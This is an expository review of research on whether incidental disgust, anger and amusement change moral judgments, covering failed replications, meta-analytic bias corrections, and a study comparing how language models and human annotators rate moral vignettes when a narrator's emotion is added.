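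Nearly all the disgust experiments test amplification. Every vignette used by Eskine and colleagues describes a transgression, as does every vignette in the first hypnosis experiment. Some later experiments suggest that disgust amplifies only judgments of "purity" violations, such as sexual or food taboos. Landy and Goodwin's review includes one in which the sound of someone vomiting made people harsher about purity violations (d = 0.92) but not about other wrongs (d = −0.06). An irritating noise, meant to cause anger, made people harsher about harm and unfairness but not about purity violations. However, one of the two vignettes whose ratings shifted most clearly under hypnosis was about bribery, which has nothing to do with purity. The results therefore conflict about which acts disgust makes people judge more harshly.

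The evidence for moralization comes almost entirely from Dan's story, the only one in the hypnosis experiments about a neutral act, and there is little evidence that anyone condemned him. May obtained an earlier manuscript of the paper that reports more about individual ratings. By May's calculation, only about 20 percent of the participants who read Dan's story with their trigger word rated him above 15 out of 100. Two people rated him above 65. This minority could account for most of the rise in the mean.

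### What theories did the results support?

Wheatley and Haidt presented their findings as support for Haidt's social intuitionist model. In *Moral Psychology*, Haidt compares moral judgments to aesthetic ones. People make them quickly and intuitively, and invent reasons afterwards if asked. Reasoning changes judgments mainly when people argue with each other. If that is right, an extra flash of disgust should change people's judgments, and they should then look for a justification. Some of the hypnotized volunteers did this. One called Dan a "popularity-seeking snob", and another wrote, "It just seems like he's up to something". Wheatley and Haidt don't say how many volunteers wrote such things, and May thinks it was probably few.

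The theoretical argument depends on a single vignette, the one about Dan, and on the small minority who rated him harshly. Amplification is compatible with the view that moral judgment comes mainly from reasoning. Disgust might draw attention to morally relevant features of an act, such as how badly the congressman has betrayed the public, and people could then reason from those features to a harsher judgment. This explanation fails for Dan because his story has no such features.

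The psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory is more specific about the role of emotion. It holds that a fast emotional response makes people refuse to push the man off the footbridge, while slower deliberation favors saving the larger number. The switch case provokes a much weaker emotional response. A pleasant mood that dampens the response should therefore make people more willing to push without changing their judgments about the switch, which is what Valdesolo and DeSteno found. *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) lists that experiment with the hypnosis and smell experiments as behavioral evidence that feelings drive moral judgment. But the disgust experiments test Greene's theory less directly, because most of their vignettes don't set a moral rule against saving lives.

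The affect-as-information account holds that people mistake a stray feeling for a reaction to what they are judging. According to *Scents of right and wrong*, this happens especially when the source of the feeling is ambiguous or goes unnoticed. The account predicts that disgust should affect judgment most in people who attend to their bodies, and should stop affecting it once people identify the cause. The results for body consciousness fit the first prediction. The second could explain why the strong smell had no more effect than the mild one and why the gooey substance had no effect.

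But this makes the account hard to test. If disgust changes the ratings, one can say that people misread the feeling, and if it doesn't, that they noticed where it came from. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to measure whether participants identified the source. Wheatley and Haidt came close by separating out the volunteers who remembered the hypnotic suggestion, but they analyzed only those who had forgotten it. One volunteer who remembered it wrote that the word "still disgusted me anyway and affected my ratings", which is the opposite of what the account predicts, though it is only one person's report.

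Dan's story doesn't fit this account well either. As van Dijke, van Houwelingen and colleagues (2017) explain in *So Gross and Yet so Far Away*, the account predicts that people rely on their feelings most when other information is missing or hard to process. But Dan's story is short and clear, and it describes nothing wrong.

All three theories allow disgust to make people harsher, but none predicts by how much. For comparison, May used an experiment on fonts by Simon Laham, Adam Alter and Geoffrey Goodwin. Participants rated an act 7.54 out of 10 for wrongness when it appeared in an easy-to-read font after three stories in a difficult one, and 8.70 when the fonts were swapped. That difference is about 13 percent of the length of the scale. The mild smell moved ratings by 10 percent of their scale, and the hypnotic trigger word moved the average rating for the transgressions by 9 percent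 in one experiment and 4 percent in the other.

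## Have the effects of incidental emotion on moral judgment been replicated?

The effects of disgust on moral judgment have mostly not been replicated. Larger experiments failed to reproduce the results of the bitter drink and written memory experiments, and psychologists now disagree about whether the effect is tiny or zero. There is much less evidence on anger and amusement, and the disgust results can't be assumed to apply to them.

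### Fifty experiments on disgust

In 2015 Landy and Goodwin combined the disgust experiments in a meta-analysis, a weighted average of the results of separate studies. They searched four databases using broad terms and asked researchers in the field for unpublished results. They included experiments that induced disgust by means unrelated to the moral question and then measured a moral judgment or something close to one, such as a punishment. They found 51 experiments with 5,102 participants. Twenty were unpublished, and one of those measured only judgments of neutral acts, which leaves 50 that test amplification.

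Each experiment contributed one effect size d, positive if disgust made people harsher. The main estimate is a random-effects average:

average d = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / (vᵢ + τ²)

Here vᵢ is the sampling variance of experiment i, which shrinks as the experiment gets larger, and τ² is an estimate of how much the true effect varies between experiments. Larger experiments get more weight, but including the same τ² in every weight makes the weights more even.

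The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.19. On a 100-point scale where ratings have a standard deviation of 14, that is a shift of about 1.5 points. Landy and Goodwin calculate that an effect of this size explains 0.3 percent of the variance in people's judgments.

The individual effects range from −0.38 to 1.44, and by the usual calculation about two-thirds of the variation is beyond what sampling error would produce. The two largest effects come from experiments with 45 and 30 people on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. Disgusted players rejected more unfair offers, which may reflect moral judgment or pride. When Landy and Goodwin left out all three experiments on economic games, the average effect fell to 0.08.

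They also checked whether disgust mainly affects judgments of purity violations, as several of the published experiments had reported, and found that it didn't. The average effect was 0.10 for purity violations and 0.11 for everything else.

### Correcting for the experiments nobody published

Because a small experiment needs a larger effect to reach significance, publication bias leaves a trace: the small experiments in print show larger effects than the big ones do. Egger's regression tests for this pattern. It fits a line of the form

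d = b + a × SE

where SE is the standard error of each experiment and a should be zero if small and large experiments agree. For the 31 published experiments, Landy and Goodwin found a = 1.15, significantly above zero. At that slope, an experiment with 30 people in each of two groups would overshoot a very large one by about 0.30, and an experiment with 200 in each group by about 0.12.

A procedure called trim-and-fill estimates what the average would be without the imbalance. It removes the most extreme small experiments on the crowded side until the rest are symmetrical, then finds the center of those that remain. Then it puts the removed experiments back and adds an imaginary mirror image of each. If the center is at zero, the mirror image of an experiment with d = 0.97 is at −0.97. Here the procedure added ten imaginary experiments, and the average became −0.01, with an interval from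 −0.12 to 0.10.

Landy and Goodwin report in their abstract a corrected average of −0.01 alongside the overall average of 0.11, but they corrected only the published experiments, which averaged 0.17 before the correction.

The trim-and-fill estimate could be too low or too high. The ten experiments it adds are hypothetical, and small experiments can show larger effects for reasons other than bias. A laboratory that feeds people bitter herbs one at a time will test fewer people than an online survey, and it may also disgust them more. Trim-and-fill can't distinguish this from bias, so it may correct too much. But Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson pointed out in 2014 that it tends to leave estimates too high, which is partly why Landy and Goodwin chose a version that usually adds more missing experiments.

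Two simpler checks use only data from real experiments. The average effect in the unpublished experiments that Landy and Goodwin obtained was 0.03, close to the corrected figure. The five largest experiments in their list, with 258 to 375 people each, have an average effect of about −0.07 when weighted by size. One of the five compared disgust with a feeling of cleanliness, which might itself affect judgment, but the average is −0.03 without that experiment. Three of the other four are unpublished experiments by Baron, Royzman and Goodwin, and Goodwin also co-wrote the meta-analysis, so independent confirmation would be useful.

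### Taste and smell

The method of inducing disgust did seem to matter. Disgusting tastes and smells had an average effect of 0.37 (interval 0.15 to 0.60). Pictures, films and other visual methods averaged 0.13, imagined or remembered disgust 0.04, and a mixed group that included hypnosis 0.01. Two theories of disgust predict roughly this order. One holds that disgust began as a way to reject bitter poisons, and the other that it evolved to keep people away from disease, which they often detect by smell.

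But the 0.37 estimate comes from only eight effect sizes, and these appear to come from just four experiments with 286 people in total, because Landy and Goodwin counted purity violations and other violations separately. The two famous experiments, the bitter drink experiment and the smell experiment by Schnall and colleagues, found effects of d = 1.16 and d = 0.75. The other two, both later smell experiments, found almost no effect. Ugazio, Lamm and Singer used the same kind of fart spray with 58 people and got d = 0.10, and an unpublished experiment by Pascale Russell with 54 people got d = −0.04.

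If each of these experiments split its participants evenly, their combined effect is about 0.03, with an interval from roughly −0.34 to 0.40. This makes an effect of 0.75 unlikely but is compatible with a modest one. The experiments were also imperfect replications. Russell asked about disapproval of pedophiles or Islamic fundamentalists instead of using the original vignettes, and Ugazio and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in their experiment that might explain its failure to replicate the effect.

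Kendall Eskine's doctoral dissertation includes an unpublished follow-up to the bitter-drink experiment, in which 27 people were given the bitter drink while they judged vignettes from the hypnosis experiments. The effect was 0.11, about a tenth the size of the published one.

### Is 0.11 an upper bound?

Landy and Goodwin call their estimate of 0.11 a plausible upper bound, because many of the experiments may have caused moral disapproval along with disgust. In the toilet scene from *Trainspotting*, a drug addict digs through a filthy public toilet to get his drugs back. Viewers may be disgusted by the toilet, but they may also disapprove of the addict and carry that disapproval over to the next person they judge. Someone seated at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter for not cleaning it. Landy and Goodwin think this problem affects nearly all the experiments, since deliberately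 disgusting people without warning is itself a small wrong.

Case, Oaten and Stevenson used a cleaner method in two experiments. They showed participants pictures of rotting animals and of insects on food, with nobody in the pictures to blame. Neither experiment found a reliable difference in moral judgment (d = 0.05 and 0.17).

The figure is an upper bound only if the remaining flaws all inflate the effect. Defenders of amplification propose a flaw that would hide the effect instead. According to the affect-as-information account, people discount a feeling once they notice its source, so experiments with an obvious source of disgust would underestimate the effect of a subtle one. Schnall and colleagues had already explained their failed experiment with the gooey substance this way.

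Landy and Goodwin object that almost any failure to find an effect could be excused the same way. Most of the experiments confirmed that participants felt disgusted, so a critic can't easily say that the disgust was too weak. But if a critic can always say that it was too strong or too obvious, and nobody specifies the right amount beforehand, no result could count against the hypothesis. They also note that participants given the bitter drink could hardly have missed the source of their disgust, yet the reported effect was one of the largest.

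None of the 50 experiments in the meta-analysis was large enough to reliably detect a true effect of 0.11. An 80 percent chance of detecting one that size requires 1,299 people in each of two groups, and the largest experiment had 375 people in total.

### The reply from Schnall and colleagues

Schnall, Haidt and colleagues, who ran the smell, desk, memory and film experiments, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings Then Drew the Wrong Conclusions*. Some results in the meta-analysis favor their view, because the overall average effect is significantly above zero and the average for taste and smell is larger.

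Ghelfi and colleagues attribute two more specific arguments to the reply. One is that disgusting tastes should influence moral condemnation especially strongly. The other is that disgust in general should work best on people who don't realize it is affecting their judgments. Schnall and colleagues had argued since 2008 that people who attend closely to their bodies respond more strongly. If so, an average over everyone would understate the effect on those people.

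Landy and Goodwin (2015) stood by their interpretation in *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, But Appropriate*. The philosopher Butterfill, in the university course notes *Moral Intuitions and Emotions*, says that they made "some interesting concessions". Their original article was already fairly guarded, saying that the analysis can't distinguish between theories that put emotion first and those that put reasoning first, and that the lower bound of the effect is still unknown.

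Later experimenters tested predictions from the arguments about taste, awareness and the body. Averaging the same fifty experiments again could not have settled the dispute.

### The bitter drink in eleven samples

Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) chose to replicate the bitter-drink experiment because it had a very large effect, a very small sample and wide influence. They did so through a program in which students repeat published experiments under supervision. The replication consists of eleven studies at eight universities, five in the United States and three in Europe, with 1,137 participants, compared with the 54 analyzed in the original. Each laboratory registered its materials and plans in advance and had outside reviewers check a video of a practice session.

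The original experimenters supplied their vignettes, but the replicators had to reconstruct the cover story, which presented the drinking as part of a study of how arm movements affect thinking. Participants drank a shot of bitter herbal liquid, fruit punch or water, judged three of the six vignettes, drank another shot and judged the other three.

The drink was certainly disgusting. On a seven-point scale, people rated the bitter liquid 5.84 for disgust, the punch 1.95 and the water 1.36. Their moral judgments barely differed:

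| Drink | Mean wrongness (0–100) | Bitter drink compared with this one (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Bitter | 70.65 | |
| Water | 68.94 | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.26) |
| Fruit punch | 71.29 | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.09) |

The effect sizes in the last column are Hedges' g, a version of d corrected for small samples. The corresponding effects in the original experiment were 1.09 and 1.22.

Ghelfi and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. Both comparisons passed with a margin of 0.30 in either direction, so an effect larger than that is unlikely. The comparison with water would have failed with a margin of 0.20. The replication therefore rules out anything like the original effect, but not an effect as small as Landy and Goodwin's 0.11. It was never likely to rule that out, because only 752 people drank either the bitter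 liquid or water, under a third of the number needed to detect an effect that small reliably.

One result supports the hypothesis. When Ghelfi and colleagues analyzed all the participants together in a regression, those who drank the bitter liquid judged about three points more harshly than those who drank water, a statistically significant difference. The largest single sample, 439 people at Brunel University London, also showed a small effect of the bitter liquid compared with water (0.24). But people who drank fruit punch judged at least as harshly as those who drank the bitter liquid, both at Brunel and overall, which disgust can't explain. Ghelfi and colleagues suggest that drinking anything with a flavor may have a slight effect, which explains their data at least as well as disgust does.

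The special sensitivity of conservatives didn't reappear. The samples with enough conservatives to analyze included 142 of them, and among these the effect was 0.21 compared with water and −0.46 compared with punch. Both intervals are very wide. The first runs from −0.58 to 1.00, so the data contradict the original effect of 2.21 but don't tightly constrain smaller differences between conservatives and liberals.

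The vignettes are a weak point. People's ratings of the six acts were only loosely related to each other (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.50). This noise makes a real effect look smaller when measured as d, but it doesn't shrink the raw difference, which was under two points out of 100. People given the bitter drink also didn't judge any single vignette more harshly than both other groups did.

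The laboratories registered their studies in advance and Ghelfi and colleagues reported all eleven, so these estimates don't need a correction for publication bias. Doubts about trim-and-fill were reasonable in 2015, but readers can now conclude that the published effects were too large without relying on that method.

### Did disgust work on people who suspected nothing?

At the end of the session, participants said what they thought the study was about. Of the 933 people whose answers Ghelfi and colleagues had, about 58 percent had no idea, 36 percent had guessed part of the hypothesis and 6 percent had guessed all of it.

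Participants who suspected nothing made harsher judgments after the bitter drink than after water (72.4 against 67.9). Among those who suspected something, the difference was reversed and not significant. Schnall and colleagues would expect this pattern, and the later data support this argument better than any other in their reply.

Even among unsuspecting people, those who drank the sweet punch gave a mean rating of 72.2, practically the same as those who drank the bitter liquid. The comparison with water has a further problem, because the drink affected who became suspicious. About 61 percent of the bitter group did, compared with only 39 percent of the water group. Excluding suspicious people therefore removes a different share of each group, and random assignment no longer guarantees that the remaining people are alike. Those who became suspicious of the bitter drink might be more skeptical,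 or might judge more leniently anyway. The first hypnosis experiment made a similar selection by analyzing only volunteers who had forgotten the suggestion.

The participants also answered the question after rating how disgusting their drink was, which may have given some of them the idea.

### Do body-conscious people respond more?

Johnson, Wortman and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, tested the claim about bodily awareness in two samples totaling 1,412 people. They had people write about a disgusting memory, as Schnall and colleagues had done with 69 people. Disgust did not directly make judgments harsher. Sensitivity to bodily states made no detectable difference in either study, nor did the accessibility of mood, which they measured in the second.

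The finding about bodily sensitivity matters most. The original memory experiment found an effect only in body-conscious people, so finding no average effect in a new experiment would be consistent with it. But Johnson and colleagues, using a sample twenty times as large, also found no such difference between body-conscious people and everyone else. They conclude that their results don't support large effects, and the results can't justify a stronger conclusion. They used only written memories, so someone could still argue that body consciousness matters when the disgust comes from a film or a dirty room.

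Other proposed moderators have had less scrutiny. Individual experiments have reported that disgust affects moral judgment only in people with poor control of their attention, or only in those who are bad at telling their emotions apart, or only in those low in mindfulness. Landy and Goodwin found too few experiments on any of these traits to combine their results.

Van Dijke and colleagues proposed instead that the effect depends on psychological distance. In one of their experiments, 234 people wrote about something disgusting or looked at a picture of a landscape, then judged violations they imagined happening nearby or far away. The effect of disgust was 0.26 for distant purity violations, which was borderline significant, and −0.11 for nearby ones. Distance made no significant difference for other violations.

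A second experiment in the same paper also found that disgust affected judgments of distant violations. But in the first experiment, the researchers excluded 29 people for failing to describe something physically disgusting. Only the disgust group had that task, so all the exclusions came from that group, which may have left the groups unequal. If distance does matter, we should expect different vignettes to give different results, but that doesn't restore the general claim that disgust makes people harsher.

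### Hand-washing and the top of the scale

Schnall, Benton and Harvey reported in 2008 that people who washed their hands after watching the *Trainspotting* scene judged less harshly than people who didn't, supposedly because washing relieved the disgust. The effect was 0.85 in 43 people. In *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* (2014), Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan repeated this experiment and another on cleanliness, using the original team's materials and samples with a better than 99 percent chance of detecting effects of the original size. The effect of hand-washing was −0.02 in 126 people.

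Schnall objected that so many of the new participants chose the most severe ratings that there was no room for a difference to show (a ceiling effect). *There is no ceiling effect in Johnson, Cheung, & Donnellan (2014)* (Yarkoni, 2014) disputes this. In an account published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Schnall also cites two independent replications by Kimberly Daubman that showed a cleanliness effect. Both repeated the experiment that primed people with the idea of cleanliness. That experiment didn't involve disgust, so the replications don't support the amplification hypothesis even if their results are right.

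A ceiling on the ratings could also hide an effect of disgust, because disgust is supposed to make ratings more severe. But it probably doesn't explain the result of the bitter-drink replication, because ratings there averaged around 70 out of 100, which left most people plenty of room to be harsher.

### Experiments since 2020

Matsuo, Mukai and Taknaka (2023), in *The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust*, repeated a Japanese experiment from 2014 in which people wrote about a disgusting memory. They calculate that the original effect size was 0.88, among the largest in this literature. In their online sample of 498 people, the effect size was within 0.05 of zero for every type of vignette, including neutral ones.

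This would be strong evidence if the participants had felt disgusted, but at the end of the survey, those who had written about something revolting reported no more disgust than those who had described an ordinary day at home (3.72 and 3.87 on a seven-point scale). Perhaps the writing task didn't work online, or it worked briefly and the difference had faded by the time people had judged all sixteen vignettes. Either way, the experiment shows that the method is unreliable, but it provides little evidence about how disgust affects people who feel it.

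The story of Dan was supposed to show that disgust makes people condemn neutral acts. Jylkkä, Härkönen and Hyönä tested this and concluded that it does not (*Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions*, 2021). Landy and Goodwin had earlier found a small average effect on neutral acts (0.21) in thirteen experiments. The effect was 0.33 in the published experiments and a non-significant 0.14 in the unpublished ones.

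Not every recent review is negative. Butterfill notes that a 2025 meta-analysis by Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini reaches "quite different conclusions" from Landy and Goodwin's. He isn't certain why, but thinks it's partly because the 2025 analysis doesn't focus on incidental disgust and is less rigorous about confounds. If he is right, the two analyses largely answer different questions, because someone who feels disgusted by an act and condemns it may just be reacting to the act itself.

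Researchers have become more doubtful about the effect of incidental disgust on moral judgment since the early reviews. In 2013 Hanah Chapman and Adam Anderson wrote that almost all the experiments on disgust or cleanliness had reported effects on moral judgment. By 2018 Chapman, citing Landy and Goodwin, called the effect of incidental disgust small at best. Another review that year, by Jared Piazza and colleagues including Landy, concluded that "robust evidence is lacking for a unique effect of disgust on moral judgment". Butterfill also changed his mind. In his recorded lecture he answers "overwhelmingly yes" to the question of whether the 2008 experiments count as evidence, but he now writes in his notes that he will drop this answer when he updates the recording. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* (2024) still calls it unclear whether the effects replicate or are specific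 to disgust.

### Anger, amusement and discomfort

Piazza's conclusion includes the word "unique", so other unpleasant states might still have the effect attributed to disgust. In the first experiment in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments* (Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox, 2016), people judged offenses with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. Those with a hand in ice water judged most harshly, especially when the offense was moderate. In a second experiment, people exposed to the imitation vomit punished purity violations more harshly than other violations, while those exposed to ice water punished the other violations more harshly. Cheng, Ottati and Price also reported that several arousing emotions besides disgust made people's judgments harsher.

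If any strong unpleasant feeling makes moral judgments harsher, the theories that give disgust a special moral role are wrong even where the experiments succeed. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with the film experiment by Schnall and colleagues, in which sadness and disgust had different effects. It also doesn't explain the bitter-drink replication, in which people who had enjoyed a sweet drink judged as harshly as those who had drunk the bitter one.

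The important claim about anger, from a 1998 experiment by Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock, is that people who are angry about one thing punish unrelated wrongdoers more severely. Landy and Goodwin's meta-analysis of disgust doesn't test this claim, because they excluded conditions that induced anger, even from experiments that also included disgust.

The problem of moral disapproval is also worse for anger, since a film that makes people angry will usually show somebody behaving badly. An irritating noise involves no wrongdoer, and in the experiment by Seidel and Prinz it made people judge harm and unfairness more harshly. That result supports an effect of irritation on judgment, but their experiment didn't repeat the 1998 one, which concerned blame and punishment in cases of negligence. A convincing replication would need the original cases, a source of anger that involves no wrongdoer, and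 enough people to test whether the effect weakens when participants expect to justify their decisions, as the original reported.

Valdesolo and DeSteno found that a comedy clip affected judgments of the footbridge dilemma but not the switch dilemma. A replication should test directly whether the two effects differ, because a significant effect on one dilemma and a non-significant effect on the other don't show that they do.

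Disgust experiments with similar dilemmas offer little guidance. In Argo's dissertation, people at a filthy desk were harsher about killing one person to save more people in the first experiment (0.47) and more lenient in the second (−0.22). Ong and colleagues flashed disgusted faces too briefly for people to notice and found, in samples of 21 to 27 people, that judgments of such killings became milder. These results conflict, and even consistent evidence about disgust, an unpleasant emotion, couldn't confirm or refute a claim about the effect of amusement.

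### Where each effect stands

Some of the original methods have had no serious second test. Landy and Goodwin's collection contains no hypnosis experiments apart from the two by Wheatley and Haidt. The closest is an experiment by David and Olatunji, who trained 61 people to associate the word "part" with disgust and found that they judged vignettes containing it no more harshly. The collection's only later dirty-desk experiments are Argo's two, which used different moral questions and didn't check whether anyone felt disgusted. The original desk experiment did check, but didn't show that the desk made people feel disgusted.

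More experiments have tested films. A second published experiment with the *Trainspotting* scene found an effect of 0.29 in 122 people, mainly on judgments of purity violations. Four unpublished experiments, with 258 people in total, used a clip of a woman who vomits in a dirty bathroom, then takes gum out of the toilet and chews it. Their average effect was about −0.02.

In the table below, "supported" means that later, larger studies found the effect. No effect met this standard. "Unsupported" means that the later evidence doesn't show the effect, though a small one may still exist. "Untested" means that the table lists no later evidence, or only evidence that doesn't adequately test the original claim. Numbers are standardized effect sizes, with 95 percent intervals in parentheses.

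| Effect | Original estimate | Best later estimate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust makes judgments of wrongdoing harsher, all methods | 0.17 in published experiments | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.10) after correction for publication bias | Unsupported |
| Bitter drink, compared with water | 1.09 | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.26) | Unsupported |
| Bitter drink, compared with a sweet drink | 1.22 | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.09) | Unsupported |
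| Bitter drink, among conservatives | 2.21 against both other drinks | 0.21 (−0.58 to 1.00) against water | Unsupported |
| Bad smell | 0.75 | 0.10 and −0.04 in two small experiments | Unsupported |
| Disgusting memory, among body-conscious people | Harsher judgments; 0.04 in the whole sample | No detectable effect of disgust or body consciousness in 1,412 people | Unsupported |
| Disgusting film | 0.27 | 0.29 in one experiment, about −0.02 across four others | Unsupported |
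| Hand-washing after a disgusting film makes judgments milder | 0.85 | −0.02 | Unsupported |
| Disgust makes neutral acts seem wrong | 0.81 for Dan's story | 0.14 (−0.06 to 0.34) in unpublished experiments | Unsupported |
| Hypnotic disgust makes judgments of wrongdoing harsher | 0.53 and 0.25 | No hypnosis experiment; 0.11 with a conditioned word | Untested |
| Dirty desk | 0.13; harsher judgments among body-conscious people | 0.47 and −0.22, with different moral questions | Untested |
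| Anger increases punishment of unrelated wrongdoing | More blame and punishment | No estimate from the disgust studies | Untested by the disgust studies |
| Comedy clip increases approval of pushing the man | More approval | No estimate from the disgust studies | Untested by the disgust studies |

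## Did the people and the models receive the same treatment?

Nearly all the failed replications involve an emotion felt by the person judging, such as disgust from a bitter drink. Saim and Jiang instead gave the emotion to the person who acted. A reader who learns that the puppy buyer feels remorse could use that information even if a bitter drink has no effect on moral judgment. The failure to replicate the bitter-drink effect is therefore little evidence about how people respond to a remorseful narrator.

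The theory behind Saim and Jiang's study is about the judge's own feelings, but they explain their results by what an emotion reveals about the narrator. They suggest that relief implies the narrator expected trouble and knew the act was wrong, that pride can look callous, and that remorse shows the narrator recognizes the wrong. A judge could draw all these conclusions without feeling any emotion.

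Some of the sentence templates also change the narrator's motive, not just the narrator's mood. "Feeling anger" describes a state that accompanies the act, while "out of anger" gives the motive for it. A parent who cuts a daughter off from the internet out of compassion has a different reason from one who does it out of anger, and it is normal to judge an act differently when the motive differs. GPT-5.1 chose whichever template sounded most natural, and Saim and Jiang pool the results, so their averages combine the effects of mood and motive.

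### How a wrongdoer's emotion changes blame

The human experiments most comparable to these vignettes are ones in which the wrongdoer has the emotion. *Asymmetry in Judgments of Moral Blame and Praise* (Pizarro, Uhlmann and Salovey, 2003) reports three. In one vignette, Jack smashes the window of a car parked too close to his, in one version "calmly and deliberately" and in the other out of "overwhelming and uncontrollable anger".

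In the first experiment, 189 Yale undergraduates each read about one type of act (good or bad, and impulsive or deliberate) and rated how much praise or blame the actors deserved. The students blamed people less for impulsive bad acts than for deliberate ones (t = 5.43). If the four groups were about equal in size, the effect was roughly d = 1.1, ten times Landy and Goodwin's average for incidental disgust. The students gave similar praise for impulsive and deliberate good acts (d of about 0.27, not significant), and the effects on blame and praise differed significantly.

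Pizarro and colleagues think people ask whether the actor wanted to have the impulse. Someone carried away by anger probably wishes they hadn't been, while someone carried away by sympathy probably doesn't mind. In the second experiment, with 47 students, some vignettes added that the actor would rather not have had the impulse. Students blamed the bad actors in these vignettes less and praised the good actors less. In the third, 37 students rated how much the actor wanted the impulse. The mean rating was 6.8 out of 9 for good acts and 4.8 for impulsive bad ones. Controlling for these ratings removed the asymmetry between praise and blame. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the students' verdicts could have shaped their guesses about what the actor wanted.

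"Feeling remorse, I did X" resembles the sentence added in the second experiment, since both indicate that the actor doesn't fully endorse the act. On this account, people should judge a remorseful wrongdoer more mildly. The experiments with students can't show how much difference the word "anger" should make, because they compared anger with calm deliberation, which may make vandalism look worse. Saim and Jiang compared anger with no mention of any state of mind.

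The result also depends on what the judge has to rate. Halmesvaara, Harjunen and colleagues (2020), in *How bodily expressions of emotion after norm violation influence perceivers' moral judgments*, had 60 people in Helsinki read about minor offenses, such as pushing on a crowded subway platform, and then look at a photograph of the offender. Offenders who looked ashamed seemed to understand the wrong much better than those with a neutral face (6.00 against 3.51 on a nine-point scale, d of about 2.1). But people wanted to punish the two almost equally (4.46 against 4.80, d of about 0.23, not significant). In a later experiment with 924 people, shame indirectly reduced the wish to punish by making offenders seem to understand what they had done. An emotion can therefore change a reader's view of the person a great deal while changing the verdict only a little. A judge may also answer differently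 when asked whether an act is acceptable than when asked whether the actor deserves blame.

Most of what is known about wrongdoers' emotions concerns remorse. *The 'emotional defendant effect'* (Van Doorn and Kunst, 2025), a review of experiments on legal decisions, notes that the role of defendants' other emotions remains unclear. *Feeling One Thing and Doing Another* cites a meta-analysis by Proeve and Tudor, in which an offender's remorse reduced punishment more for lesser offenses such as cheating than for manslaughter. Most of the Reddit situations are minor, so one might expect remorse to affect judgments of them.

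Readers may not believe the Reddit narrator's remorse, though. The story presents Jack's anger as fact, while the narrator is reporting a private feeling to strangers and may want their approval. *Defendant Remorse, Need for Affect, and Juror Sentencing Decisions* raises a similar worry about defendants whose apologies don't match their manner.

Research on compassion is separate from the research on disgust. *Selfish or Selfless?* (Barasch, Levine and colleagues, 2014) found in six studies that people take emotion as a sign of good character in someone who helps others. *Understanding how motives and emotions driving prosocial actions impact the moral assessment* (Espinosa, 2024) recommends a plan to replicate two of the six. Evaluators need such replications before they use any of these findings as a standard, because the disgust replications are not evidence for or against them.

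### Where people and models differ

Saim and Jiang's averages for positive and negative emotion conceal large differences between single emotions.

| Narrator's emotion | Acceptability in the models | Acceptability in the four annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | Largest rise of any positive emotion | Rose by 0.3 to 1.9 points |
| Pride | Fell in most models | Similar to the models |
| Remorse | Rose | Rose in all four |
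| Anger | Fell | Between −1.1 and +0.6 points |
| Disgust | Fell | No consistent direction |

People and models broadly agree about compassion, pride and remorse, and differ mainly over anger and disgust. The annotators also differ from each other. With sadness, one annotator's ratings barely moved, while another's rose by 2.0 points.

Remorse makes the gap in the averages harder to interpret. Excluding remorse lowers the mean shift for negative emotion from +0.15 to −0.38 in Qwen-3-30B and from −0.24 to −0.47 in GPT-5.1. Saim and Jiang report this calculation only for the models. Remorse raised all four annotators' ratings, so it may also explain some of their overall rise of 0.25 with negative emotion. Without remorse, the human average might be close to zero or negative.

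The annotators' results for single emotions are also imprecise. Each annotator rated 100 situations, so if GPT-5.1 used the six negative emotions about equally often, each saw anger in about 17. Suppose an annotator's shifts have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, similar to that of several models. The annotator's mean shift for anger would then have a margin of error of about 0.7 points, so some of the disagreement between annotators is probably noise.

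GPT-5.1 also chose emotions to suit each situation, so remorse and anger appeared with different acts. If people regret small lapses and get angry in family quarrels, comparing remorse with anger partly means comparing lapses with quarrels. To separate the effect of the emotion from the effect of the act, an experimenter would have to pair every emotion with every act, even when the pair sounds odd.

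The models' harsher ratings for anger are compatible with the experiments in which anger reduced blame. The same judge might find angry vandalism worse than vandalism with no stated emotion, and calm vandalism worst of all. An evaluator could test this by giving the models both versions of Jack's story and a third that doesn't mention his state of mind.

In Saim and Jiang's second dataset, about what people deserve, the narrator's emotion has less bearing on the answer. One item claims that the narrator is justified in expecting a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is their anniversary. If an anniversary is a good reason, it is still a good reason when the narrator is angry. Yet anger lowered the ratings of reasonable claims by 1.50 points in Qwen-3-8B and 2.02 in Qwen-3-30B. These shifts are better evidence of an irrelevant influence than a shift in the puppy story would be. Remorse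 had little effect on most models' ratings of unreasonable claims, which makes sense because regret doesn't make a bad reason good. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, whose ratings of such claims rose by 1.70 points.

### A prompt that asks for a change

In their rating prompt, Saim and Jiang showed each model the original situation and both emotional versions together. They told it to rate each version independently, but also to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added". The model had to write one sentence explaining its rating and another comparing the emotional version with the original.

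A demand effect is a response that participants give because they have worked out what the experimenter expects. The models had little to work out, because the phrase "how much" presupposes that acceptability changes, and the three versions differ only in the emotion and a few words around it. A language model also produces each rating from all the text before it, including any ratings it has already given. Ratings of 4, 5 and 3 give the model a difference to explain in its comparisons, which three ratings of 4 would not.

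Such a prompt could enlarge a real shift, or produce one in a model that would rate the three versions identically if it saw them separately. It probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, since GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash shifted little with the same prompt. But some of the difference between these models and the smaller ones may come from how readily each follows a hint.

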